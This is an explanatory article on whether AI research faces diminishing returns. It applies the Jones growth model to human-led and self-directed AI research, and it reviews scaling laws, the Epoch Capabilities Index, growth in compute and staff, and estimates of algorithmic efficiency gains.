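# Returns to human-led and self-directed AI research

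## What are diminishing returns to AI research, and how could self-improvement change them?

Artificial intelligence improves mainly because companies train models with more computing power (compute) and because researchers find methods that get better performance from the same amount of compute. Economists and forecasters often measure progress in methods as algorithmic efficiency, written A, which is the inverse of the training compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches that level with half the compute, A doubles. Research has diminishing returns when each further doubling of A takes more research effort than the last. Research effort here means all the human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments used to find better methods.

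The pace of AI research depends on how hard improvements are to find and on the size and skill of the workforce looking for them. A common claim treats these two factors as one, holding that diminishing returns slow research led by people but would not slow research by AI systems that improve themselves. On this view, people pick the easy ideas first and then struggle, while an AI that has made itself a better researcher brings more ability to the next, harder problem. But someone can believe that ideas get harder to find for every researcher, human or artificial, and still expect AI progress to accelerate, because the workforce might grow faster than the difficulty.

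AI research can be organised in three ways. People can do all the work. They can also use AI to write code, run experiments and read papers while still choosing the questions and making the main decisions, which is still human-led research. In self-directed research, AI systems choose, run and judge the work themselves.

Work in 2026 is mostly of the middle kind. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found in November 2026 that people remain in control and that much of the recent speed-up comes from their use of AI as a research assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a response printed in ETV Bharat's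 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised the same METR report as finding no "strong diminishing returns" that would stop progress from accelerating further. That finding concerns people with very good AI assistants at one company, and whether it also applies to AI systems working without people depends on an argument that long predates them.

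### Good's argument and the gap in it

The argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

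Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if every machine in the series can design a better one, the improvements need not stay the same size or arrive at a steady pace, let alone a rising one. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He gave an example of how it could fail, in which a 10% gain in intelligence might yield only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, with each later gain half the one before. Every machine in that series still designs a better successor, as Good supposed, but even if the series continues forever, the combined gains never exceed about 21% above the starting point.

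Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he was still inclined to think the thesis plausible because small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what gets designed. Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This argument seems to merit less weight than he gave it, because it compares two designers facing the same state of knowledge. It is evidence that ability matters a great deal at a given moment, but it provides very little evidence about whether the next discovery will be harder than the last.

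He also pointed out that whether gains shrink can depend on how intelligence is measured. For any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Algorithmic efficiency avoids some of this problem, because halving the compute required means the same thing under any definition of intelligence. But A measures something narrower than what Good had in mind.

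*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good's sentence as an example of treating full automation of AI research as enough for runaway progress. The paper defines "automatability" as the point where AI can make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. It distinguishes this from acceleration, since a laboratory could automate all of its research and still see progress slow down.

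### The Jones model

Predicting how self-improvement would change the returns to AI research requires a model of how research effort turns into progress. Most recent writing on the question borrows one from the economist Charles Jones. In the early 1990s, the leading theories of economic growth implied that if a country permanently devoted more resources to research, its growth rate would rise permanently. Jones (1995) pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers had been growing exponentially while growth rates stayed roughly flat, so more and more researchers were producing the same rate of progress. A companion paper, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995), modified the standard model to fit that fact.

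Applied to AI, the model states that A grows faster when more effort goes into research, and grows more slowly the higher A already is. As a formula:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here R is research effort and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponents do the interesting work.

β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. With β = 0.5, a doubling of A cuts the growth rate to about 71% of what it was, if effort stays the same. With β = 0 there would be no such drag. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the fishing-out effect.

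λ measures how much a bigger effort helps at any one time. If λ were 1, twice the effort would give twice the pace. In practice researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating, which Ord calls stepping on toes, so λ is usually taken to be below 1. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort raises the pace by about 52%.

The return to research, r, is the ratio λ/β, which equals the long-run growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort. Published estimates of r for different kinds of software fall on both sides of 1. Whether r is above or below 1 matters a good deal in one of the cases below and little in the others.

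(Some care is needed with the letter. Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is a different quantity, although it crosses 1 at the same point.)

### One example, three kinds of effort

All three cases use the illustrative values λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so r = 1.2. They differ only in what happens to effort.

Suppose first that effort stays constant, with the same number of equally able people using the same computers every year. Every doubling of A lowers the growth rate by the same proportion, so each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next ones take 17, 24, 34 and 48. Progress never stops, but it falls further and further behind exponential growth. People usually mean this when they say that human research runs into diminishing returns.

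Constant effort is a poor model of human research, because effort has grown over time. If effort instead grows at a steady rate, that growth raises A's growth rate, while the rise in A makes further progress harder and lowers it. A's growth rate falls when it is more than 1.2 times that of effort and rises when it is less, so it settles at 1.2 times. If effort doubles every year, A eventually doubles every ten months, and continues to do so for as long as effort keeps doubling.

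By the end of each doubling, the laboratory needs about 1.78 times the effort it had at the beginning, so its returns are diminishing even though a chart of its progress doesn't show it. Smooth progress is therefore weak evidence that ideas are not getting harder to find. Testing that requires looking at the inputs as well, as Jones did for the economy as a whole.

*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, considers the case where AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. It defines A as the number of human-equivalent research hours that a given amount of computation delivers. Research effort is then proportional to A, so when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much research.

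Each doubling of A therefore has two effects on the pace of research. The larger workforce multiplies it by 1.52, and the greater difficulty multiplies it by 0.71, for a net factor of about 1.07. Each doubling therefore takes about 0.93 times as long as the last, so the first four take 12, 11.2, 10.4 and 9.7 months. If the formula held without limit, A would reach infinity about fifteen years after the start. The acceleration is gradual at first, however. After ten doublings, when A has risen about a thousandfold, the doubling time has only fallen from twelve months to six.

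That result depends on the values of β and λ. If β is raised to 0.8 and λ stays the same, r = 0.75. The workforce effect is still 1.52, but the difficulty effect is now 0.57, so their product is about 0.87. Self-directed research then slows down, and each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last.

| What happens to effort | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | Each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last | Each doubling takes 1.74 times as long |
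| Grows at a steady rate | A settles at 1.2 times that rate | A settles at 0.75 times that rate |
| Grows in proportion to A | Each doubling takes 0.93 times as long | Each doubling takes 1.15 times as long |

In the middle column, progress slows, holds steady or speeds up depending on the row, even though β is 0.5 throughout. The AI systems in the bottom row are no better at finding easy ideas than the people in the top row, and doubling A makes the next improvement just as much harder for both. Self-improvement can speed up progress without ending diminishing returns, by making research effort grow with the results.

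The right-hand column shows the opposite of the popular claim. Human researchers whose numbers and computers grow steadily keep up a steady pace, while self-directed AI on a fixed stock of chips slows down, though less than human researchers with fixed effort would. Both kinds of research have diminishing returns in this model, so knowing that returns diminish isn't enough to tell which will be faster.

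Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. In the first version, the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs eighteen, so the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. In the second version, the next doubling needs only three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half, and the doublings keep getting shorter. Improvements get harder to find in both versions, but progress accelerates only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

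By contrast, some older arguments for runaway progress left out diminishing returns. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work. Once AI does the work, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total. In the Jones model, this corresponds to β = 0 (no fishing out) and λ = 1 (no stepping on toes). Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete. With the milder values in the table, the same feedback produces either a gentle acceleration or none.

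The third case, in which effort might grow with results, has at least one precedent in economics. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the growth rate of population was roughly proportional to its size. Better technology fed more people, who then developed more technology.

The assumption of strict proportionality is shakier. A measures the compute needed to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run one, and the two need not fall together. Epoch AI cautions that research needs experiments as well as thought. If better software does little to reduce the compute an experiment uses, doubling A less than doubles research effort, and the simple model overstates the case for acceleration. The model also understates the case in one respect. Ord notes that a model of this kind describes an explosion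 of labour, with ever more researchers of the same ability. Good was writing about researchers who become more intelligent, and AI systems could pursue that as well whenever it was more productive.

### A one-off speed-up and self-sustaining acceleration

Much of the disagreement about AI research is over the immediate effect of AI taking over the work, and much is over what happens afterwards. Even a large immediate effect would be little evidence about the pace of later progress.

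Suppose the researchers in the earlier example, with fixed effort, β = 0.5 and a doubling time of 12 months, get a new generation of AI tools that multiplies their effort by ten once and then stops improving as a research aid. The pace jumps about fourfold, so the next doubling takes three months. The one after that takes a little over four, then six, then eight and a half. After these four doublings, which take a little under two years, the doubling time is back to 12 months and still lengthening. Without the tools, the same four doublings would have taken about seven years. A one-off speed-up like this could be enormously important, and it would look like the start of an explosion to anyone who watched only the first few months.

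Forethought makes a similar separation for full automation. As a ballpark figure, it suggests that the sheer number of AI researchers available at that point might cut the doubling time of AI software from around six months to a month or two. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on r. In its example with r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. (This arithmetic ignores duplicated work. With λ = 0.6 and the same r, each doubling would take about 20% longer than the last, rather than 35%.)

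Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI systems being sufficient to accelerate progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. The third case with β = 0.5 meets it because the chips are fixed and no people are involved. The tenfold boost does not, and neither does steadily growing effort, where progress continues only because someone keeps adding researchers or computers.

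An intelligence explosion in the formal sense is a stronger condition than faster-than-exponential growth, because it requires capabilities to go to infinity in finite time. In the Jones model with effort proportional to A, both happen if r is above 1, and neither happens otherwise. Ord shows that this link is a by-product of the model's mathematical form. If A rises at a rate proportional to A × log(A), for instance, growth outruns every exponential and keeps accelerating, yet A stays finite at every date. He also doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real process to reach infinity. The usual view is that some limit takes over first, though the formula might fit well for a long time before then. In practice, therefore, how long growth would keep accelerating matters more than whether the formula reaches infinity.

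Research by people with AI assistants falls between the cases in the table. If the assistants double everyone's productivity but never improve, they provide a one-off gain. If each new model helps more than the last, effective research effort grows with results, though perhaps much less than proportionally, so a fuller condition has to include how strongly effort responds to AI capabilities. The Indian Express reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That speedup is compatible with either a one-off gain or one that grows with each model. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue without growth in outside inputs, and those inputs are still growing at the leading laboratories.

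## Does scaling show that human-led progress is getting more expensive?

People who claim that human-led progress is getting more expensive usually point to how much compute companies put into each new generation of models and how much performance improved as a result. Much of the evidence consists of scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to many training runs to relate a model's performance to its compute, data or size. Because a scaling law holds the training method fixed while compute varies, it measures returns to compute and provides no direct evidence on whether new methods are getting harder to find.

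### Prediction error falls slowly

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text (strictly the next token, which may be only part of a word). It gives every candidate a probability. Its prediction error, or loss, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05:

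loss = constant × compute^(−0.05)

Measured by loss, returns to compute diminish severely. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Each further tenfold increase removes 11% of a smaller number, so a loss of 3.0 falls to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

That formula is now mostly of historical interest. The 2020 work had implied that most extra compute should go into larger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published in 2022 by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. It is usually called the Chinchilla paper, after the model it introduced. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher and more than four times the data, and it beat Gopher with the same compute. The return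 on compute therefore depends partly on how well researchers divide it between model size and data, and research can improve that division.

The Chinchilla formula also has a floor, because text is never fully predictable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form:

loss = floor + constant × compute^(−α)

The return on extra compute looks much larger when loss is measured from the floor instead of from zero. With a floor of 1.7, a current loss of 1.95 and α = 0.15, which are close to what the Chinchilla fit implies for a model of that size, ten times the compute cuts the loss by only about 4% but removes about 29% of the error above the floor. Both percentages are correct, but quoting only one can make the same training run look like a poor investment or a good one.

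Power laws still describe ordinary training on text. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports approximate power laws in compute for standard language models over the budgets it covers. But *From Approximation to Emergence* treats such a law as a local fit, because different training regimes can have different slopes and no theorem guarantees that a slope will continue.

Reinforcement learning changed scaling more than Chinchilla did. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and receives a reward for good answers. From late 2024, companies used it heavily to produce reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Because the training rewards correct answers, its gains may not show up as lower error in predicting the next word of ordinary text. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished.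 The loss curves therefore measure only part of what companies now gain from compute.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index rises steadily

An alternative is to score models on what they can do. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that each model has a single capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

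score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which lets them compare models that never took the same test. The fit doesn't use compute or release date. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 150.

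Capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so multiplying compute by ten adds about the same number of points wherever a model starts. Cunningham and colleagues ran a regression across models in Epoch AI's data and found a slope of about 6.5 points per unit of natural logarithm. A tenfold increase in compute is 2.3 of these units, so it adds about 15 points.

Epoch AI's own work supports the straight line but gives a lower slope for compute alone. Ho and colleagues compared models within each of three Llama families from Meta, where the training recipe is the same but compute differs. Their average slope converts to about 4 ECI points per unit of the natural log of compute, or about 9 points for ten times the compute.

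The gain from more compute varies a good deal between model families. In Epoch AI's more recent table, the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters scores 98.4 and the one with 70 billion scores 113.6. Training ten times as many parameters on the same data takes about ten times the compute, so this gain matches the 15-point figure almost exactly. For Llama 3.1, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters took about fifty times the compute and raised the score from 115.4 to 129.0, which is only about 8 points per tenfold increase in compute.

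The estimates of 9 and 15 points probably differ because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a regression across all models attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. Fifteen points is a fair estimate of the gain that has accompanied a tenfold increase in compute, while nine is probably nearer to the effect of compute alone. Both figures rely on older models because data on training compute have been scarce since 2024, so outsiders can't properly check whether the trend still holds for the models now at the top of the index.

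### The same models on different scales

A third scale is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores predict the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85). According to Epoch AI, 5 points on the ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index launched. At that rate, the 15 points gained from a tenfold increase in compute make the horizon about eight times as long.

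The table shows these relationships for an imaginary series of models. The starting values are arbitrary, and the loss column uses the exponent from 2020.

| Training compute | Loss | Typical probability given to the right word | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5.0% | 100 | 1 minute |
| 10 | 2.67 | 6.9% | 115 | 8 minutes |
| 100 | 2.38 | 9.2% | 130 | about 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 12.0% | 145 | about 8.5 hours |

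The reductions in loss shrink from 0.33 to 0.29 to 0.26. The ECI gains are constant, and the time horizon grows exponentially with the index. The probability column contains the same information as the loss column with the logarithm undone, yet its gains grow from 1.9 percentage points to 2.3 to 2.7. Chalmers's worry that a change of scale could reverse the conclusion therefore applies to the standard measures of AI progress.

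Compute doesn't have increasing returns even when progress is measured by time horizon. Doubling the task length takes a bit more than twice the compute if a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, and about 3.6 times the compute if it adds 9.

A single benchmark can also mislead about the returns to compute, because its scores rise with compute only over a limited range. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10^24 operations barely beat random guessing. Above that level, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so these gains must eventually vanish even if the models keep improving at the same rate.

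### Which scale tracks general intelligence?

None of these scales measures general intelligence directly, and loss seems the weakest guide to it. Loss is an average over every word in a text, including the many that any competent reader could guess. A model that gets much better at predicting the few words that a proof depends on might barely lower its average loss. Shrinking improvements in loss are therefore little evidence that gains in intelligence are shrinking.

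The ECI covers far more of what people mean by intelligence, but its straight line also calls for some caution. Epoch AI says a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but warns that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI. The size of a point depends on the assumed S-curve, and stretching the upper end of the scale would bend the line without changing the ranking of models. Benchmarks also aren't independent of the models, since people write new tests around whatever current models fail at and companies train for the tests that get attention.

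A single score also hides how much a model's performance varies between areas. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led with 167 to Astra's 164.

Time horizons have the most concrete units, and they may be the most relevant measure for judging whether AI could take over research, because research involves long tasks. But there is no reason to think that going from one minute to two is as much progress as going from one month to two. The available tasks also lean heavily towards programming, where a computer can check the answer. Time horizons could grow exponentially on such tasks while judgement, or the ability to learn unfamiliar work, improves much more slowly.

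Claims about inputs depend less on the choice of scale. Each new generation of leading models has taken several times as much compute as the last, regardless of how much better one thinks it is. Generations have clearly become more expensive in this sense, but whether progress has become more expensive depends on how much progress each generation brings.

### How fast the inputs have grown

The figures below for compute, training cost and chips come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The spending figures come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and the staff figure comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who took it from Epoch AI's company data.

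| Input | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× | since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | current trend |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 (about 6× in 2023) |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 |
| Total staff at frontier laboratories | 2–3× | 2023–2025 |
| Spending on compute at Anthropic | 4× | recent trend |
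| Spending on compute at OpenAI | 3× | recent trend |

Training compute for the five largest models at any time has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Costs have risen more slowly than compute because chips have improved. The figures roughly agree, since 3.5 times the money at 1.49 times the performance per dollar gives about 5.2 times the compute.

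The training compute figure matters most for scaling, and it has become harder to verify as companies have disclosed less. Other trends suggest that capacity for larger runs kept growing. The record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. But capacity is only indirect evidence of training compute, because a company can use a data centre to serve customers or run many small experiments instead of training one huge model.

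Figures for final training runs also leave out most of the compute used for research. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. The staff figures overstate research effort because they count everyone at a company, not only researchers. Laboratories publish almost nothing about how much inference compute they use for research, and that compute matters more as AI systems take on more of the work.

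For chips, the slowdown from about 6× to 2.5× is fairly clear. Epoch AI also sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

### Progress sped up in 2024

Progress at the frontier has sped up, whereas one might expect the index to flatten if human-led progress were running out of easy gains. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, though it warns that values from before 2023 are very uncertain. It gets a similar result when it divides the data differently. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, while models without reasoning have improved by only 6.

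At five times the training compute per year, 8 points a year comes to about 11 points for each tenfold increase, and 15 points a year comes to about 21. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore came with almost twice the progress it had before. (This assumes that training compute kept to its trend after 2024, and it includes everything else that improved at the same time.)

The evidence for an acceleration is less clear. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, after which growth was 1.95 times as fast. But their detection method reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in artificial data that had none. Their result on real data also fell just short of the twofold threshold they had chosen, and a single break in one series would be weak evidence on its own.

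Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a better test because it compares how well eight possible growth curves predict later data on four measures. The ECI, the METR time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best description used separate straight lines for ordinary and reasoning models, with a one-off jump between them and a slope roughly two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so the data don't determine a growth rate.

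The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts at those problems and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on conditions like these. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change in trend might not be visible. Still, the three measures that sped up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where companies can easily check answers and so train models heavily on them. It seems quite likely that general ability has accelerated less than the headline index.

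### Researchers and Moore's law

The most systematic evidence of diminishing returns outside AI comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The paper defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it, after adjusting for researchers' wages. Research productivity fell in nearly every field they studied, including farming, medicine and computer chips. For the United States as a whole, it halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

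Moore's law is their best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the mid-2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Total staff at AI laboratories, growing two to three times a year, would rise 18-fold in roughly three to four years. The same method applied crudely to the ECI suggests a steep fall in productivity. Over two years, staff grew between four- and ninefold, while the pace of the index slightly less than doubled. Points gained per employee would therefore have fallen by between a half and four-fifths, and some of the points still gained came from larger training runs. But headcount is a poor measure of the number of researchers, because a company that starts selling a popular product hires many people for other reasons, so the direction of the estimate seems more trustworthy than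 its size.

The 18-fold increase in research effort was also spread over about 21 doublings of chip density, so each doubling needed only around 14% more effort than the one before. That puts the return to research, r, at about 5, far above the threshold of 1.

### Diminishing returns, or a trend that people paid for?

One reading of the AI record is that rising spending has hidden diminishing returns. Companies multiplied training compute by five every year and doubled or tripled their staff, while the index rose linearly. Epoch AI once credited about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to larger scale, so much of that progress would presumably not have happened without the extra inputs. Spending also can't keep growing this fast indefinitely. If the cost of a training run keeps multiplying by 3.5 each year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $150 billion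 in four years.

On another reading, the trend held because laboratories could get the inputs they needed. Better models attracted customers and investors, whose money paid for more chips, and each dollar bought more computing power than the year before. Chip makers sustained Moore's law for decades in much the same way. AI revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but outside investment still pays for most of the laboratories' spending. The supply of inputs therefore depends on investors' expectations as well as on revenue.

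Both readings are consistent with the same figures, and both imply that progress would slow if inputs stopped growing and nothing replaced them. They differ over how worrying that is. Since 2023, growth in chip sales has fallen by more than half while the pace of the index has nearly doubled, which is some evidence against the view that progress simply follows the supply of hardware. It isn't decisive, because laboratories could still put a larger share of their chips into one training run, and reinforcement learning arrived at about the same time.

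The diminishing-returns reading also tends to conflate the cost of larger training runs with the difficulty of finding better methods. If a tenfold increase in training compute raises the index by only 9 or 15 points, scaling is expensive, but the next good idea may be no harder to find than the last. Judging that requires removing the contribution of larger training runs from the index and comparing the remaining gains with the research effort that produced them.

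## How fast have algorithms improved, and how much depended on larger training runs?

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate how much extra training compute alone would have improved performance and credit the rest to better methods. Economists infer productivity growth in the same way, by subtracting what extra workers and machines would explain from the growth of output. In both fields, the remainder also contains everything that the estimate left out or got wrong. If a study underestimates how much compute helped, it will credit too much of the improvement to better methods.

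### Effective compute

Forecasters combine the two sources of progress into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a laboratory uses 4 times as much compute as last year and its methods have become 3 times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 12-fold. Its new model should perform as well as one trained with last year's methods and 12 times last year's compute. Because the factors multiply, researchers usually divide the credit in proportion to the factors' logarithms, which in this example gives compute 56% and algorithms 44%.

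Researchers estimate the efficiency gain by dividing the compute that last year's methods would have needed to match a new model by the compute the new model actually used. If last year's methods would have needed 12 times last year's compute, but the laboratory used only 4 times, efficiency tripled. The first figure is harder to get because companies rarely train last year's methods at this year's scale, so researchers have to use a scaling law to predict how those methods would have performed.

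Tracking the resources needed to reach a fixed target avoids some of that difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues use the loss of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, the training time needed to reach that loss had fallen by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year. Training time isn't quite the same as compute, since code that keeps the chips busier shortens a run without reducing the number of operations. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, and a method that helps a small model reach an old target may not help a large one by the same factor.

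### Estimates between 3 and 60 times a year

The most widely used figure, about 3 times a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They studied pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Their data covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, amount of training data and loss on standard text collections. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and let both of its inputs improve with time:

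loss = a / (effective parameters)^α + b / (effective data)^β

The effective quantities grow exponentially each year even if the actual quantities stay fixed, and the fitted growth rates measure progress in methods. These rates imply that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), so efficiency rose about 2.7-fold a year (interval roughly 1.8 to 6.3).

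Progress at about this rate from 2014 to 2023 compounds to a 22,000-fold gain, but the paper warns that its data include no directly observed gain as large as 10,000-fold.

The same study found slightly faster progress after each cut-off year it tested from 2016 to 2020, but only the 2017 cut-off showed a pronounced difference, and the test could easily have missed a modest change. It found no sign by 2023 that progress was slowing.

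The benchmark study by Ho and colleagues from 2025, which developed the method behind the ECI, gives a higher figure. It assumes that

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is the return to compute that the team measured within the Llama families, and b is the quality of a model's methods. On average k was 0.168 (in the paper's own capability units), and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Getting the same rise from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much, so efficiency improved about sixfold a year. When the team followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the figure was nine.

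Because k is in an exponent, small differences in it greatly change the estimated rate of progress. The Llama 2 family alone gives a k of 0.20, which implies fourfold progress a year. Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12, which implies 20-fold progress a year, and the team could not explain why Llama 3.1's return to compute was so low. Across the families, the plausible range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50 times a year.

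Anson Ho, who led both of the studies above, reviewed the published estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess for the whole training process is about a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. This includes post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into a useful assistant or a reasoning model. Hardly any public data exist for that stage. Ho found one annual estimate, a threefold improvement, which Anthropic gave without explanation, and an analysis that equated the first reasoning models with roughly a tenfold gain in compute on some benchmarks. His tenfold estimate is therefore largely a judgement about how much the older studies missed.

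The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper fits a line through models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

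| Estimate | Evidence | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of 231 models, 2012–2023 | Pretraining | about 3× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark capability scores | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Review of earlier estimates | All training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Most compute-efficient models, 2023–2025 | Catch-up, including post-training | 16–60× | 2–200× around an overall guess of 20× (80%) |

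Even the interval in the first row is probably too narrow. Epoch AI's review cites a later calculation with updated data that widened it to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

### Why the estimates differ

MIRI's figure is so high partly because it measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an already achieved level of capability falls. Later developers can copy known methods and can also train a small model on a larger model's outputs, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's training run gives a gain of more than thirtyfold, but that saving depended on someone having trained BERT first. The compute needed to catch up could therefore fall 60-fold a year while the frontier advances much more slowly. Frontier progress matters more for self-improvement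 because the most advanced system has no better model to copy.

Fitting trend lines through a handful of record-setting models also gives erratic results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, xAI's leading model, and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A trend line through these two models would imply a fivefold gain in compute efficiency every month, or about 240 million-fold a year.

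The measured rate of progress also depends on the accuracy target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed to classify images with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every three weeks. Fewer models meet a demanding target, and they span a shorter period, so one good release can dominate the trend.

The statistical approach also has problems. The 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill, an economist and one of Cunningham's co-authors, argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the published rate.

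*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three figures that nearly coincide: Epoch AI's halving time of eight months, based on falling loss; a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, based on an insider's impression; and an estimate of about 3 times a year, based on the falling prices of open models. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the three are different quantities and could match by chance.

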